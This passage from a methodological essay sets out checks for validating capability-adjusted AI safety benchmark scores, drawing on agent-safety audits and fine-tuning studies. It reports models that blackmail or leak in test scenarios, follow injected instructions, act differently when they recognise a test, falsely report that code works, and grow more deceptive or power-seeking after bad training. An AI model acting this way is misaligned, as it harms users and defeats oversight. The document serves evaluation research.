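Zhu's two tests can show whether a benchmark adds something new, but not whether that new thing is a disposition. Researchers need a series of further checks for that, and they can start with those that take the fewest resources so that they rule out a bad residual early.

Wang and colleagues applied most of these checks in their audit of agent-safety benchmarks. They tested up to 22 models from nine developers, released in 2024–25, on four benchmarks. R-Judge tests how well a model judges records of other agents' work, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks on request. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main results concern the other three benchmarks. The baseline was the average of standardised MMLU and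 GPQA scores, which the team measured themselves under one protocol.

### Repeating the measurement

The simplest check is to measure the same models twice and see whether their residuals agree. Wang and colleagues approximated this by splitting each benchmark's questions into random halves and comparing the models' scores on the two halves. All three safety benchmarks had a reliability of at least 0.96. Removing the part of R-Judge's F1 score that MMLU predicts lowers its reliability only from 0.96 to about 0.91.

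Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and splitting one run in half doesn't measure variation between runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small open models 876 harmful prompts, each under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Depending on the model, the classification of the response changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, for example from refusing to complying.

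Much of this instability averages out in a long test. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of refusing on a quarter of the prompts and responds to each of the others the same way every time. This randomness would give its refusal rate a standard error of 0.7 points in one run of 876 prompts. With 50 prompts, the standard error would be 2.8 points, which is enough to matter for a residual of five points.

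The repeat should also change details that ought not to affect the disposition. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026), a model played a text adventure and declared whether it had completed its quest, while the game engine recorded whether it actually had. Adding one sentence to explain what counted as success cut false declarations from 18 of 59 to 0 of 58. A residual from the original wording would have made the model look dishonest, when the main problem may have been unclear instructions.

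### Agreement with a different test of the same disposition

Running a test again also repeats its flaws, so the next check needs a second test with different questions and scoring. Wang and colleagues compared the safety scores with three outside measures. This table gives the correlations after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA, with every scale turned so that higher is better or safer:

| Safety score | Success at customer-service tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
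|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, safe records judged correctly | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so this pair should agree. With a single jailbreak prompt, the second test was too easy. Half of the models refused every request, so there were no differences among them to predict, and the adjusted correlation was 0.50. It rose to 0.72 when Wang and colleagues averaged over three jailbreak prompts.

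AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe, but this can't explain most of the agreement. When Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the share of tasks that a model refused, as judged by a Gemini model, the correlation fell only to 0.67.

A broader "safety" residual would do much worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. W was 0.10, which for four rankings implies an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs. The benchmarks cover three kinds of risk, so the disagreement isn't evidence against any one of them, but it is a good reason not to average them into a single safety score.

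### Independence from unrelated qualities

A measure of willingness to do harm shouldn't also measure skill at customer service. After adjustment, none of the safety scores had a statistically detectable association with success at customer service tasks. But with 18 models, Wang and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger. The interval for AgentHarm's correlation ran from −0.79 to 0.23, so a strong negative relation remains possible.

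The whole interval has to lie close to zero to support a claim of independence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an "equivalence bound" for this purpose, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For a correlation, narrowing that range to ±0.2 would take about 69 independent models, even if the observed correlation were exactly zero.

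Sometimes the scoring rule makes a score depend on an unrelated quality. If π is the share of unsafe records, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), which is 0.690 on R-Judge. OpenAI's o3-mini judged 97% of the safe records correctly but scored only 0.702 because it missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records judged correctly, gives o3-mini 0.76 and the program 0.5.

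The scoring rule can even reverse the sign of an adjusted correlation. On a common panel of 18 models, Wang and colleagues correlated four R-Judge scores, all calculated from the same verdicts, with avoiding blackmail and leaks:

| R-Judge score | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of safe records judged correctly | +0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.19 |
| F1 | −0.29 |
| Share of unsafe records caught | −0.46 |

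None of these correlations is statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it looks more like an effect of strictness than of discrimination, because differences in strictness would push the first and last correlations in opposite directions.

### Predicting behaviour outside the benchmarks

The blackmail and leak scenarios are closer to the behaviour that people worry about. Each model made 100 decisions in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of them and o3-mini in 1%, so there was plenty of variation to predict.

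The adjusted safety scores predicted the outcome weakly at best, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.37 in the first table. This result is more inconclusive than negative, since the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. The outcome was also noisier than the benchmarks, with a reliability of 0.70, which limits its correlation with even a perfect predictor to about 0.84.

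More capable models, as measured by MMLU and GPQA, did better at customer service (+0.60) but tended to blackmail and leak more (−0.44). A safety score that rose with capability and was not adjusted for it would therefore have looked like a good predictor of useful work and a bad predictor of restraint, whatever disposition it measured.

A model may behave differently in a fictional scenario if it recognises that it is being tested. Kaplan had two language models rate how test-like his questions seemed, and their average rating was 6 out of 7. The questions they rated most test-like gave much the same results as the others, which is mildly reassuring. Records of real use would be better evidence. For an honesty residual, a researcher could check how often each model's coding agent reports to users that a program works when the logs show that it failed.

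### Repeating the result on new models

Several of Wang and colleagues' early findings shrank as they added models:

| Correlation | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (safe records) with AgentHarm | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge (safe records) with MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| R-Judge (safe records) with avoiding blackmail and leaks, adjusted | +0.41 (18 models) | +0.23 (25 models) |
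| Capability with avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |

The correlation of −0.64 across seven models is weak evidence of a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also misjudge harmless records. Seven unrelated pairs of scores produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, roughly one time in seven. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave correlations of 0.5 or stronger.

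We should expect this kind of shrinkage when researchers follow up their most striking results, because a striking result from a small panel is usually partly due to luck. Wang and colleagues handled it well. They had set a threshold of 0.30 for continuing with the third correlation in the table, and stopped when the correlation fell to 0.23. For the fourth, they predicted a value between −0.20 and +0.25 before the last round of testing. The estimate of −0.16 fell within that range, but its interval still included the original −0.44, so they don't claim the relation has changed.

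The larger panels also include the models that prompted each finding, so a cleaner test uses only the added models. Among the 19 added models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.07.

### How many models are enough

The number of independent models needed to detect a correlation r, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

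| True correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.4 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 30 |

Adjusting for one capability score raises the number of models required by one. Noise in the residuals raises it much more, because it weakens the correlation the researcher is trying to detect. If two tests of a disposition would correlate 0.5 without error, but each residual has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.3. The researcher then needs 85 models instead of 30.

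These figures are based on the assumption that each model is independent evidence, but models from one developer share data and methods, and often derive from the same earlier model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or had the same architecture. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that process images and text, the correlation between models' errors was 0.67 within the same family and 0.53 between models from different families.

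Statisticians allow for such clusters with the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to groups of similar prompts:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is how alike they are. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones. The same formula works for models from one developer. When we are estimating a correlation between two residuals, ρ is roughly the product of the shares of variance that lie between developers.

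If that share is 0.6 for both residuals, close to the 0.57 that Wang and colleagues found for resistance to jailbreaks, then ρ is 0.36. With five models per developer, the design effect is 2.44, so detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires about 207 models from more than 40 developers.

Adding more models from the same developers soon stops helping. As m grows, the equivalent number of independent models approaches the number of developers divided by ρ. With ρ = 0.36, the 12 developers in Wang and colleagues' largest panel could never provide the equivalent of more than 12 / 0.36 ≈ 33 independent models. That is enough to detect a correlation of about 0.47, but not one of 0.3.

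The practical remedy is to calculate intervals by resampling whole developers instead of single models. For the correlation between the adjusted AgentHarm score and the jailbreak test, treating the 19 models as independent would give an interval of about 0.4 to 0.9. Resampling the eight developers gave 0.17 to 0.97. That range also depends on how two models without valid AgentHarm results are scored. Whatever scores Wang and colleagues assigned to them, the correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78, but if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the interval would have included zero. I still consider this the best-supported adjusted score in the audit, but its true correlation with the jailbreak test could be anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

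### Changing the disposition by training

The checks so far compare models that differ in many ways at once. A more direct check is to train a single model so that its disposition changes but its capability stays the same, and then see whether its residual changes.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* comes close to this design. Its researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples, such as insecure code and incorrect medical advice. For almost every set, they also trained a control copy on the same prompts with good answers. They measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase in the bad behaviour, so a rise in lying from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4.

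Across hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, the average change was 0.26 in the models trained on bad examples and −0.02 in the controls. Capability fell by 1.4 percentage points in the first group and rose by 0.1 in the second. No plausible baseline would predict such a large change in behaviour from such a small loss of capability, so nearly all of the change would appear in the residuals.

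Individual tests responded very differently. Deception scores on questions from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark rose by 0.43 on average, and the hallucination score on TruthfulQA questions rose by 0.30. Scores on two sycophancy tests changed clearly, but the score on a third, in which a user doubts the model's answer and asks if it is sure, changed by only 0.005. A residual from that third test might miss a change in sycophancy.

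The experiment gives weaker evidence that each residual would measure a specific behaviour. A single component explained 77.5% of the variation in the eight behaviours' changes, and all eight loaded positively on it. Models that became more deceptive, for example, usually became more abusive too. A deception residual that rises after such training is sensitive to bad training, but it could be measuring misbehaviour in general rather than deception.

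Over-adjustment was a risk here too. After training on wrong solutions to mathematics problems, the models' GSM8K scores fell by an average of 22.6 points, probably in large part because the models had learned to give wrong answers. The researchers therefore left GSM8K out of the capability measure for that training set.

Kaplan varied the strength of the training. He fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, changing only the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked the models questions about whether they would take more resources or access than a task required. The table gives the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

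| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |

With reasoning off, the score falls steadily as the dose increases, which is much better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. With reasoning on, the same models' scores barely change until 90% of the answers are harmful. The test could detect a change of about three points in that setting, so poor precision doesn't explain this. A residual computed only with reasoning on would have missed a 30-point change that appears when a user turns reasoning off. The result comes from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

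Kaplan also tracked the model's internal activity along a direction associated with power-seeking. This reading moved steadily with the dose of harmful answers, but training on correct advice alone had already moved it about twice as far as the harmful answers then did. Without the control copy, the effect of harmless training would have been mistaken for a dangerous change.

Keeping capability fixed is hard. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) trained small models to show dispositions such as self-correction, but they mostly learned the associated phrases. One model's score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 36% to 28%. If honesty scores typically rise with capability, such a loss raises a model's honesty residual even when the model is no more honest than before.

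For this reason, *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking the general knowledge and conversational quality of any model trained to have a known trait. *Bioalignment* (2026) reports that training clearly shifted models' attitudes towards biological systems but changed their scores on five standard benchmarks by at most 2.5 percentage points.

These experiments compare scores before and after training. To validate a residual, researchers would also need a baseline fitted to a panel of other models, and would calculate

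change in residual = change in score − slope × change in capability

where the slope is how much the baseline's prediction rises per point of capability. The most informative design would train two copies of one model, one to be more honest and the other to be better at mathematics and coding. The first copy's honesty residual should rise. The second copy's should stay where it was, even though its capability has improved. If it moves, either the baseline has the wrong slope or the extra training changed the model's honesty as well.

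### A checklist for a published residual

1. **Baseline:** Did the researchers leave the target benchmark out of it, and include the skills that the target requires?
2. **Scoring:** What would a program score if it gave the same answer every time?
3. **Repetition:** Do the residuals agree between runs, and after small changes in wording or reasoning settings?
4. **Agreement:** Does the residual correlate with one from a test of the same disposition that uses a different format and a different grader?
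5. **Independence:** If the researchers report no relation with other qualities, is the interval narrow enough to rule out a large one?
6. **Outside behaviour:** Does the residual predict anything that models do in real use?
7. **Sample:** How many developers are in the panel, and does the interval come from resampling developers?
8. **New models:** Does the result hold in models that played no part in finding it?
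9. **Training:** Does the residual move when training changes the disposition, and stay still when training changes only capability?
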